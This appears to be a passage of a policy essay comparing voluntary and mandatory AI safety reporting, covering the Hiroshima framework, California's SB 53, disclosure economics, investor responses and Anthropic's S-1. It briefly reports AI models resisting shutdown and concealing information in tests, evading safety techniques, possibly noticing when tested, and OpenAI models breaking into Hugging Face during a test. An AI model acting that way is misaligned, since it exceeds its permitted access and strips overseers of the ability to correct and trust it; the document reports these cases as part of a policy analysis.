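The handbook claims that preparing a report reveals gaps between policy and practice and clarifies who is responsible for what. At Fujitsu, Momoko Hosono coordinated among the research divisions, the overseas offices and the departments for ethics, quality and security, which had different priorities. Kenji Urano of SoftBank said participation had led to better training in AI ethics and more refined internal rules for using generative AI.

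This is probably the best-supported of the arguments, though the support is testimony from willing participants. Ema and colleagues could not arrange interviews with eight of the first 19 filers, including Anthropic. Some of those interviewed had mainly reorganised public information, and they presumably learned less than those who had to gather new data internally and write additional documents.

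The benefit may be smallest at the companies whose models pose the most serious risks, because they have less to discover than a company where one person handles AI governance. Microsoft's staff wrote in the handbook that they had drawn on an existing governance framework, transparency report and internal standard. They reported closer collaboration and reusable processes for future reports, but did not mention finding a gap.

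A legal duty to report would require much of the same internal work. Supporters of voluntary disclosure might say that staff who must satisfy a statute aim for the minimum and hand the task to lawyers. Bogen and colleagues think a voluntary scheme can encourage companies to show responsibility instead of just meeting requirements, but they also warn that participants and observers may come to see the reports as another compliance effort or public relations exercise. Researchers could test the learning argument by asking companies which practices they changed because of a question on the form, then checking whether the changes lasted.

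### Candour

A company may admit to unfinished work if it faces no fine or lawsuit, whereas one that fears either will let its lawyers write the report. The handbook tells filers to value honesty over perfection and to write "not yet implemented" where that is true, with the reasons and a timetable. It also claims that investors respond well to companies that disclose their difficulties. *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency* expresses hope for a culture in which disclosure is "rewarded, not feared".

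The first reports were not especially frank, with blurred plans and missing results. Ema and colleagues could point out that the handbook appeared only in November 2025, after nearly all of those reports, so later filings are a fairer test of its advice.

But publishing a report always carries risk, even when no law requires it. The Forum's playbook says that companies hold back because they fear legal liability and damage to their reputation. Customers, journalists and opposing lawyers can all use an honest admission against the company. Aviation has dealt with similar fears partly by keeping reports confidential, but the Hiroshima framework cannot do that without giving up its purpose.

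The playbook suggests safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that disclose risks and incidents. These would help, but legislatures and regulators would have to create them, so the most promising way to encourage candour depends on the law. Supporters also want readers to give companies credit for being open and to avoid crude rankings. Ema and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. But if every company that discloses gets the same credit, companies have no reason to prefer a frank answer to a vague one.

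### From voluntary practice to law

Voluntary schemes may also show legislators what they can sensibly require. Companies try out a practice, officials see which questions produce useful answers, and a later law adopts what worked. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest frontier developers to publish the kind of safety framework that companies had promised in Seoul. That promise may not have caused the law, but it probably made the requirement easier to draft and harder for those companies to call unworkable.

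Japan may be taking a similar path more slowly. Its AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, asks businesses to cooperate with government measures but sets no penalties of its own. It lets the government investigate AI developments and cases of harm, then issue guidance. CSIS, a Washington think tank, suggested in *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* that the Hiroshima reporting framework could serve investigations of advanced models. Filing a report does not amount to compliance with the Act, as Ema told the Tokyo audience, but it can help a company prepare. Miho Naganuma of NEC, a Japanese technology company, said NEC had joined partly because it expected the framework to align with future Japanese policy and wanted industry's views included from the design stage.

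Naganuma's reason also shows the risk, since companies that help design the voluntary form may shape the law in their favour. Voluntary reporting can also delay a law. The Forum's playbook for governments says that assessing industry practice can "prevent unnecessary regulation" where enough companies show that they manage risks proactively and sufficiently. The same reports could therefore be used to develop a law or to argue against one.

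Supporters can reasonably say that a law is unnecessary if companies already behave well, and Yoshinaga accepts that Japan may need stronger measures if soft law cannot ensure responsible conduct. For that fallback to be a real safeguard, a government would have to decide in advance what counts as failure and have some way to detect it other than the companies' own reports.

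## The case for mandatory reporting

California's legislature made such a judgement in 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, begins with the legislature's findings. The legislators credited the major developers with making published safety frameworks an industry best practice, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. They concluded that reporting had to be mandatory, standardized and objective.

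The finding names no companies and gives no figures. The legislators could have taken some from Bommasani and colleagues, whose report they cited. On the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models after release. Low scores suggest that voluntary disclosure was thin, but a law might not do better. Supporters of mandatory reporting need to explain why voluntary disclosure would fail in ways that a law could fix. Their argument has five premises:

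1. The developers with the worst practices can stay out.
2. Those that take part choose what to reveal.
3. Nobody can punish a missing report, and punishing a false one is difficult.
4. A company can withdraw its promises when competition makes them expensive.
5. A pledge can look like action and so delay a law.

If all five hold, voluntary disclosure will tell outsiders least about the riskiest companies, and least at the riskiest times.

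### Staying out and leaving things out

Suppose eight of ten developers publish their safety tests and the two with the weakest safeguards do not. The eight reports could be honest and detailed, and the public would still learn nothing from them about the two developers it had most reason to worry about. People might even feel reassured if they took the eight reports as typical of the industry.

Voluntary disclosure can also push careful companies to say less. A developer that publishes an alarming test result takes the bad publicity alone, while a rival whose model has the same flaw stays quiet and keeps selling. A law that makes both publish removes this disadvantage. A press release from California State Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, presented the bill as writing voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". This argument is more persuasive than one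 about rogue firms because it does not assume that anyone is acting in bad faith.

Laws also have gaps. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, though the legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future. To extend the reach of national laws abroad, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) suggests that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil could act together and admit to their markets only AI companies that accept mandatory testing and independent audits. The argument from selection still holds if a law doesn't cover every company, provided that legislators decide who is exempt rather than each company deciding for itself.

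Bommasani and colleagues supported the second premise with examples from the tobacco and oil industries. In 1954 tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements stressing uncertainty about the dangers of smoking, while private research they funded confirmed those dangers. Researchers at ExxonMobil forecast global warming fairly accurately, but the company publicly described such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues used these cases to show that a company with the best evidence about its product's risks can also decide whether anyone else sees it. They did not suggest that AI companies share the tobacco and oil companies' motives.

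The tobacco case also shows that a mandate does little good unless legislators require the information that companies would rather withhold. The first American labelling rule, in 1966, required a single line on each packet saying that smoking might be hazardous, and the industry had lobbied for that line over stronger warnings.

### Falsehood and withdrawal

On the third premise, laws against deception apply to some false claims but not to a developer that discloses nothing. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

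The threat of a penalty also helps honest companies. If developers can falsely claim to have tested thoroughly without being punished, readers have little reason to believe one that did. Such claims become more credible when lying can lead to a fine, even if the state never prosecutes anybody. But this works only if someone has a realistic chance of discovering the lie.

A company can withdraw a voluntary safety promise, and it has most reason to do so when hurried work is most likely. The promise is easy to keep while the company is comfortably ahead, but much harder when a rival is about to release a better model and the promised tests would take another month. Managers who made the promise sincerely may then decide that they have no choice but to drop it. What companies say about regulation has already changed with circumstances. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new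 Trump era* (March 2025) described how the top AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China.

Commitments required by law can also be undone. A later government can repeal the law, much as President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order. SB 53 even lets a company weaken its own framework, but the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can abandon a voluntary promise by editing a web page, without explaining why.

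### Pledges and delay

The fifth premise is that a voluntary pledge lets a government announce that it has dealt with a problem, which eases the pressure to spend scarce legislative time on it. In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, saw the commitment as a path towards self-regulation and welcomed much of it. The following month Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, observed that the administration largely favoured voluntary safeguards and that bipartisan bills to require audits and incident reports had yet to become law.

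These events fit the argument from delay but do not prove it. An administration that prefers voluntary measures might have resisted the bills even if companies had made no pledges, and Congress struggles to pass technology laws anyway. California's experience is evidence against the argument, since SB 53 built on companies' earlier pledges. Delay is the weakest of the five premises, and the case for mandatory reporting does not depend on it.

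Critics pressed that case harder after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026), of the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that developers largely decide for themselves how to evaluate models, what makes one safe enough to release and how to disclose incidents. Branch wrote that such voluntary practices "cannot substitute for public governance". The industry responded to the break-in with new cybersecurity partnerships, which Branch called valuable but did not accept as public accountability.

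Branch goes beyond the five premises by arguing that even a perfectly honest company has no obvious right to decide how much risk the public should bear. A reporting law alone does not settle who should decide, and Branch also wanted mandatory testing before release and a government power to intervene. But officials would at least learn from the reports which risks a company had accepted on everyone else's behalf.

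### Two ways to write the law

Supporters of mandatory reporting disagree about how much a law should specify. A prescriptive law lists what every developer must report, such as the results of named tests in a common format. Readers can then compare companies, and a regulator can quickly see when an item is missing, but legislators have to know in advance which tests matter.

Under the alternative, which Bommasani and colleagues called "trust but verify", each developer writes and publishes its own framework, because developers know the technology best. The law obliges the developer to follow its framework, and outsiders check whether it does. SB 53 largely follows this design. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting such laws into practice, defends this approach on the grounds that legislators risk entrenching poor rules if they act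 early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. If companies must disclose how they manage risk, legislators can use that evidence to write better rules later.

A weakness of the design is that specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones, which gives developers a reason to be vague. Suppose that one developer promises to test its models every quarter for knowledge useful in making biological weapons, and to publish the scores, while another promises "appropriate" testing. A regulator can catch the first company skipping a quarter but would struggle to show that the second had broken its word. SB 53 limits the problem by listing topics that every large developer's framework must cover, but a company can still be vague about each of them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include how detailed frameworks should be among the choices that California faces in implementing the law.

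The other difficulty is checking whether developers comply. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. Illinois has since adopted annual audits, which Tam says will begin in 2028.

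Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to go beyond SB 53 and strengthen its capacity for independent assessment. Several contributors to their guide have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the guide, is at OpenAI. Another contributor joined the state agency that receives incident reports. These moves don't discredit the analysis, but they suggest that companies and regulators hire from the same small pool of experts.

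A law can prescribe some requirements and let developers propose others. Legislators can reasonably require companies to report incidents, because a company can state when an incident happened and what it involved without an agreed science of AI testing. Test methods change faster, which favours letting developers propose their own and then holding them to what they propose. SB 53 combines the two approaches in roughly this way.

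### OpenAI asks for binding rules

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer accepted much of the critics' case. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, including common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting. Companies would also have to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models had breached during development or evaluation, a rule that would cover incidents like OpenAI's own in July.

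NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called OpenAI's support for a federal mandate a reversal. The same day, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including some that NDTV said it had previously lobbied against. Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. "Reversal" is a little strong, because OpenAI had already come to support SB 53, but backing a federal mandate went further. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI later backed the audit requirement in the bipartisan FRONTIER Act without endorsing the whole bill.

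On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more detailed outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it would require risk assessments before training and let the government block unsafe models. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," replied Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI.

A company's request for binding rules is much weaker evidence that they are needed if the rules would help the company than if they would go against its interests. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, remarked that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. NDTV reported that critics close to the White House believe the leading companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. Ben-Shahar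 and Schneider had earlier made a similar point about the fixed costs of disclosure mandates.

Lehane answered that the rules should apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier, not to start-ups or researchers far behind it. This would protect a company with twenty employees, but it would do less for a mid-sized challenger about to cross the threshold, which is the kind of rival an incumbent has most reason to fear.

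Leading firms could also gain if a milder national law replaced strict state laws. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* supports a comprehensive federal framework that, once in place, would override state laws on the same frontier risks. A single standard would spare firms duplicated work, and the public would lose nothing if it were strict. But Bommasani and colleagues note that weaker federal regulation of tobacco overrode more assertive state efforts. The wording of a bill's thresholds, and of any clause that overrides state law, is better evidence of whether the bill is good than OpenAI's motives are.

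### Objections and replies

Cost is a concern even where there is little risk of capture. Bommasani and colleagues reply that companies already produce much of the relevant information for internal use, and that a duty to report incidents costs them little until one occurs. This is plausible, but they do not estimate the cost to AI companies. For a developer with revenue above $500 million, writing reports is probably a minor expense, although outside audits could cost far more. Governments also bear costs, and Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents. They expect the benefits to exceed the costs, but a government that passes a reporting law without hiring people to read the reports will get few of those benefits.

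Another worry is that companies will fill in the forms and change nothing, which some scholars call "transparency washing". Bommasani and colleagues propose publishing the information and planning in advance how officials will use it. This seems right, though legislators could fail to provide for it. Companies may also not report at all. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines, so a legal duty without inspections may produce fewer reports than its supporters expect. They suggest combining the duty with safe harbours or other incentives.

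Rules also go out of date. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less. Legislators anticipated this and told a state department to review the main definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass. The legislature has managed this before, amending California's data breach law several times as new threats appeared. Enforcing companies' own frameworks also helps, because a developer can update its tests without waiting for a new statute.

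Trade secrets are easier to deal with. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can give more sensitive material to the government in confidence. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows and keep the unredacted text for five years. The company still decides first what counts as secret, but an investigator can later compare the two versions, which would be impossible if the company had never written the information down.

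Supporters of voluntary disclosure stress that companies will be less candid if reporting is mandatory, and this is the hardest objection to answer. SB 53's protection for reasonable statements made in good faith should reassure some companies, and confidential reports to the state may be franker than public ones. Voluntary reports have not been especially candid either, as the first Hiroshima filings showed. Even so, lawyers will probably remove doubts and speculation from any document that could lead to a fine.

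Bommasani and colleagues explain that because a reporting duty compels speech, American courts are more likely to uphold it when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" than when it is highly subjective. A legislature can safely require a developer to state which tests it ran, what the scores were and when an incident occurred. It would have more trouble compelling an engineer to give an honest opinion that the tests missed something, so the public still depends on voluntary disclosure or a whistleblower for that.

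## Whether customers and investors reward disclosure

In a draft prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that building trustworthy AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". The company also said that the returns on its safety investments were unclear (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Yoichi Iida's "virtuous cycle" also depends on market rewards, since companies will keep reporting only if it brings them business. If the market does reward disclosure, a careless developer that discloses nothing will lose customers and investors, and legislators will have less reason to make it report.

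### How silence can count against a company

Economists call the most precise version of this argument unravelling. Good firms disclose, which makes silence look bad, so nearly every firm discloses. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of Duke University lecture slides, explains that Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) reached this result independently.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each knows its own score and can publish it or say nothing. Buyers know the five scores but not which developer has which, so they value every silent developer at the average score of the silent group.

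If nobody publishes, buyers value all five developers at 60. The developers at 80 and 100 gain by publishing, so they do. The remaining three have an average of 40, so the developer at 60 now gains by publishing too. The average then falls to 30, and the developer at 40 publishes as well. The weakest developer gains nothing by publishing, but buyers can work out its score from its silence, so they know all five scores even though no law required disclosure.

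The result changes if publishing costs 25. When everyone is silent, only the developer at 100 gains by publishing, because it keeps 75 after the cost, compared with 60 if it stays silent. Once it publishes, the average among the silent developers falls to 50, so the developer at 80, which would keep 55, publishes too. The average then falls to 40. The developer at 60 would keep only 35 if it published, so the process stops with that developer still silent and buyers unable to tell it apart from the developer at 20.

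Suppose publishing is free again but nobody can check the reports. The developer whose true score is 20 can claim 100 as easily as the best developer can. All five claim 100, so sensible buyers ignore the claims.

| True score | Free and truthful | Truthful but costs 25 | Free but impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 | 55 | 60 |
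| 100 | 100 | 75 | 60 |

The table shows each developer's earnings after any cost of publishing. In the last column, the safest developer earns no more than the most dangerous one, so the market gives neither a reason to invest in safety.

### Whether the conditions hold for AI developers

Unravelling requires that disclosures be true. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* mentions an auditor or certifier as one way to ensure this. No auditor or certifier checks the Hiroshima reports, and most of their claims are too vague for laws against deception to help ensure they are true.

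Companies must also be able to disclose information with little effort or risk. General answers take little effort to write, as KDDI found when it drafted its report with a chatbot. Detailed test results can be much riskier to publish, because they may reveal trade secrets, alarm customers or help someone sue. The condition therefore comes closest to holding for general answers, which are the information buyers need least.

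Buyers must also know that the company has something to disclose. Suppose half of the developers at every level of safety have no test results, and buyers can't tell which ones. With the same five scores and free disclosure, buyers would value a silent developer at about 51, so those with results of 20 or 40 would keep quiet. Smith's slides trace this type of model to Dye (1985) and to Jung and Kwon (1988). The model suggests that a law requiring developers to run tests could encourage them to disclose the results voluntarily, because buyers would know that a silent company had results.

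Even a developer that tests thoroughly may not know how safe its models are. Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic told investors its models' possible awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A company that sincerely admits this cannot supply the reliable safety score that the theory assumes.

The example also assumes that every buyer wants a higher score. In *Silence is Safest*, Bond and Zeng (2018) argue that saying nothing can be the cautious choice for firms that are unsure what their audience prefers. AI developers face this problem. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Other customers may have admired the refusal. The dispute was about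 limits on use, not disclosure, but a developer watching it would have learned that publicizing a safety policy can lose a very large customer.

Strong firms sometimes stay silent too. Bond and Zeng cite research on restaurants in which those with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while those with fairly high ratings disclosed theirs to stand out from worse ones. A famous developer may likewise stay silent because it assumes that buyers already think well of it. Buyers who treat all silence as a bad sign would misjudge some of the best firms.

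Finally, buyers have to be suspicious when a company withholds information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a laboratory game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender withheld something. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would act, and their predictions were strongly related to how much they withheld.

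In the example with five developers, buyers who never grew suspicious would keep valuing a silent developer at 60, and the developers at 20 and 40 would say nothing. A laboratory game is far simpler than buying software, and a large company's purchasing department is probably warier than the average participant. But the finding about feedback is worrying for AI, because someone who buys from a silent developer may not find out for years, if ever, what the developer left out.

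None of the conditions for full unravelling clearly holds for frontier developers, and their behaviour is consistent with this. Meta and xAI have not filed Hiroshima reports, and developers that report often leave out their test results. If buyers punished silence as heavily as the theory predicts, these gaps should have closed by now. Partial unravelling is still possible, since most of the leading American developers publish something.

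### Evidence from investors

Muneki Nemoto of NTT, a Japanese telecoms company, made the most direct claim that openness attracts investors. At the University of Tokyo event in November 2025, Nemoto said that NTT had publicized its AI initiatives in event presentations and elsewhere. Nemoto reported more consultations from global companies, particularly those based in Japan, and more inquiries from institutional investors in Japan and abroad. According to Tokyo College's summary, Nemoto thought this was helping to raise NTT's corporate value. Mitsuhiro Hishida, who runs the Tokyo secretariat of an international AI partnership, said at the same event that participating companies viewed the Hiroshima framework similarly.

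Nemoto gave no figures. Inquiries might have risen without the presentations, because NTT had appointed a chief AI officer the year before and investors everywhere were asking more questions about AI. More inquiries also don't necessarily mean more investment. The claim is still useful because it identifies an audience that responded, whereas the other Japanese participants mostly described internal benefits.

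Share prices would be better evidence, but the most relevant companies had none for most of the period since 2023. OpenAI is not publicly traded, and Anthropic's shares began trading only on November 19, 2026. Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have long been publicly traded, but they are so large and varied that one safety report is unlikely to affect their share prices. Researchers have instead studied how markets respond to other kinds of AI news.

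Some of their findings favour disclosure. *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings* (2025) reports that companies that made "actionable" disclosures about AI early gained an advantage, while the market penalized peers that were silent or vague. This looks like unravelling. However, investors in that study were rewarding evidence of genuine technological initiatives, which shows that they care whether a company is using AI seriously, but they may not care in the same way whether it is using AI safely.

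Investors do not always reward companies for what they say about AI. In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck examined 526 AI announcements made by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. On average, the announcing company's shares had a slight fall of 0.176% over a three-day window.

Investors respond to new models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) looks at 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Shares with high exposure to AI outperformed those with low exposure by about 1.1% over the three trading days around a release, after adjustment for the overall market. Researchers would have difficulty using the same method to isolate the effect of a safety report, because developers often publish the report on the same day as the model. They would need reports that came out separately,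 or a safety finding that surprised investors later.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) came closer to the subject of safety. Shen used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 to track news about different AI risks, and tested whether shares more sensitive to each kind of news earned higher returns. Only news about the risk labelled misinformation had a reliable effect. The shares most sensitive to it outperformed the least sensitive by roughly half a percentage point a month, after standard adjustments.

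The label is a little misleading, because coverage of this kind peaked mainly when governments acted on AI, as when the EU passed the AI Act, but also when technology firms made voluntary safety commitments. In Shen's interpretation, investors want compensation for uncertainty about AI policy. News about the safety and failure of AI systems did not form a distinct enough topic to test. Even a null result there would have settled little, because investors can spread their money across many companies and so need no extra return for the risk of an accident at one of them, even though the accident could hurt that company's shares.

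Jiang and co-authors, cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may be rewarding candour, or they may have marked the shares down earlier, when they first read about the risk. In the second case, disclosure changed the timing of the loss but not its size. Fadare and Wang, in *Corporate Digital Responsibility Disclosure and Firm Value*, propose testing whether a reputation for digital responsibility limits the fall in a company's share price after an AI controversy.

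None of these studies measures how investors respond when a frontier developer publishes a safety report. Supporters of the virtuous cycle therefore have some evidence that markets punish companies for being vague about AI, but no direct evidence that markets reward them for disclosing its dangers.

### What investors get under legal liability

Companies that sell shares to the American public must tell investors about their material risks, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They can be liable for material misstatements and misleading half-truths. Before a listing, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review the prospectus, known as an S-1. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that they may ask the company to substantiate its claims or say more about its risks. This makes the SEC a forum in Bovens's sense, with powers to question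 that no reader of a Hiroshima report has.

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, and it published its S-1 on October 26. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document. SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June, had 38 pages of them in its filing.

Much of this section was unusually frank for a sales document. Anthropic disclosed that its models had tried to resist shutdown and conceal information in tests, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company said models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". Anthropic also warned that the whole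 insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. By contrast, its Hiroshima report of April 2025 had mostly referred readers to the company's own web pages.

Liability does not explain all of this candour, since Anthropic had been discussing such dangers publicly for years. But a company that has warned of a risk is harder to sue when the risk comes true, so its lawyers have good reason to list whatever might go wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a specialist in stock market listings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Readers can learn little from a long list of things that "could" happen about how likely they are.

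In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) made the opposite criticism, that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both criticisms can be right, because ninety-odd pages can cover a wide range of possible lawsuits and still give little space to the risk that most worries the company's own researchers.

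Disclosure of figures is also uneven. Anthropic left a table of its contractual obligations blank in the October filing, then filled it in a week later with a total of $895.4 billion. Wang and Soni found that the draft they saw of the mandatory disclosure did not say how much the company spent on safety research. Anthropic had voluntarily revealed more on this point earlier in September, when it published a related figure, that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week.

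Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well securities filings cover AI harms in general. They collected 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. They used language models to sort the incidents and the risks described in the filings into 24 types, and checked samples by hand. They could compare filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents. In half of these cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident.

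Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had warned investors about. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings contained no matching warning before or after.

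This test was generous, since a company passed if it had named the right type of risk, and almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about its AI as a whole. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. Investors who assume that a company facing liability would have mentioned any serious problem may therefore mistake silence for good news.

The companies may not have broken the law. The legal test is whether information matters to investors, so harm to a Turkish newspaper counts only if it is likely to cost Alphabet money. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest either requiring companies to disclose harms to people other than investors as well, or having public authorities hold companies to account so that such harms become expensive for them.

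Disclosure might become less useful to investors as more companies make it, because a warning that every company gives doesn't help investors tell companies apart. The share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Allmendinger and colleagues recount that companies that disclosed cybersecurity risk were once more likely to suffer a breach later, but that this link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed.

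Securities law covers some developers that voluntary schemes miss. Meta and xAI's owner have to describe their risks to investors. Meta's annual report of January 2026, for example, mentions attacks that plant hidden instructions for AI agents. But the law applies only to companies that raise money from the public. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signalled it would not go ahead. The public cannot read the risk section of OpenAI's filing while it stays confidential.

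### Revenue and reputation

Anthropic's warnings did not put investors off. Orders reached about six times the number of shares available, and the stock closed its first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). This demand does not show that investors were rewarding disclosure. Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from $1.2 billion a year earlier, which was reason enough to want the shares, and most of the warnings were already known.

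Some analysts did read gaps as bad news. Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, scored the company on its computing suppliers and said it would lower the score if the S-1 lacked a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029. Unravelling depends on investors making this kind of inference, but here it concerned chip supply rather than safety. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the L.A. Times that investors should be more immediately concerned with what "model misbehavior" means for AI companies' ability to grow than with any threat to humanity.

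Evidence about customers is more indirect. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic said that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore its revenue, and that frequent releases are inherent to staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to users' dislike of several of its models and the strength of a rival from OpenAI. Caution can also cost money directly. Anthropic told investors that it may have given up near-term revenue by limiting the release of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities.

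This evidence doesn't prove that customers ignore safety information, because many may never see it. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* describes how Anthropic relies on people who like its chatbot, Claude, to recommend it at work. In the same S-1, the company acknowledged that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood", but few of these users will have looked for health information in a securities filing.

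For frontier models, the claim that safety disclosure wins customers still rests largely on statements by companies that sell AI. For a fair test, researchers could offer purchasing managers two models with the same price and abilities, provide a checked safety report for only one, and record which they choose. Governments could also compare the bids they receive before and after they start asking for such reports.

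Reputation can also change independently of revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reported that in the week of the listing, safety advocates published an open letter accusing Anthropic of a reckless attempt to amass power, and protesters gathered outside its headquarters. The company still raised $81 billion. Its critics were not buying its shares and had little power over its sales, but they may have more influence over its staff. Anthropic warned investors that employees who had joined because of its safety mission could lose trust in management if they thought the company was falling short. A developer that depends on a few researchers has reason to worry about that even while its sales are growing.

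## Whether companies keep their voluntary promises

Even if the market rarely rewards safety disclosure, a company might keep its promises for other reasons, such as to protect its standing with governments or its staff. Researchers can test this fairly directly, because AI developers made a series of public promises from 2023 onwards, when hardly any law required them to do what they had promised.

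### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. There were eight commitments. The companies agreed to:

- test their models with internal and external red teams
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- secure the weights of unreleased models
- reward outsiders who report flaws
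- develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on their models' capabilities, limitations and risks
- study risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies against 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the wording of the eight commitments. The promise about red teams, for example, became three indicators: whether the company tests internally, whether it uses outsiders, and whether the tests cover every risk on the White House's list. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if it had published the evidence itself by December 31, 2024, so leaks and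 press reports did not count.

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%, and no company satisfied all 30 indicators.

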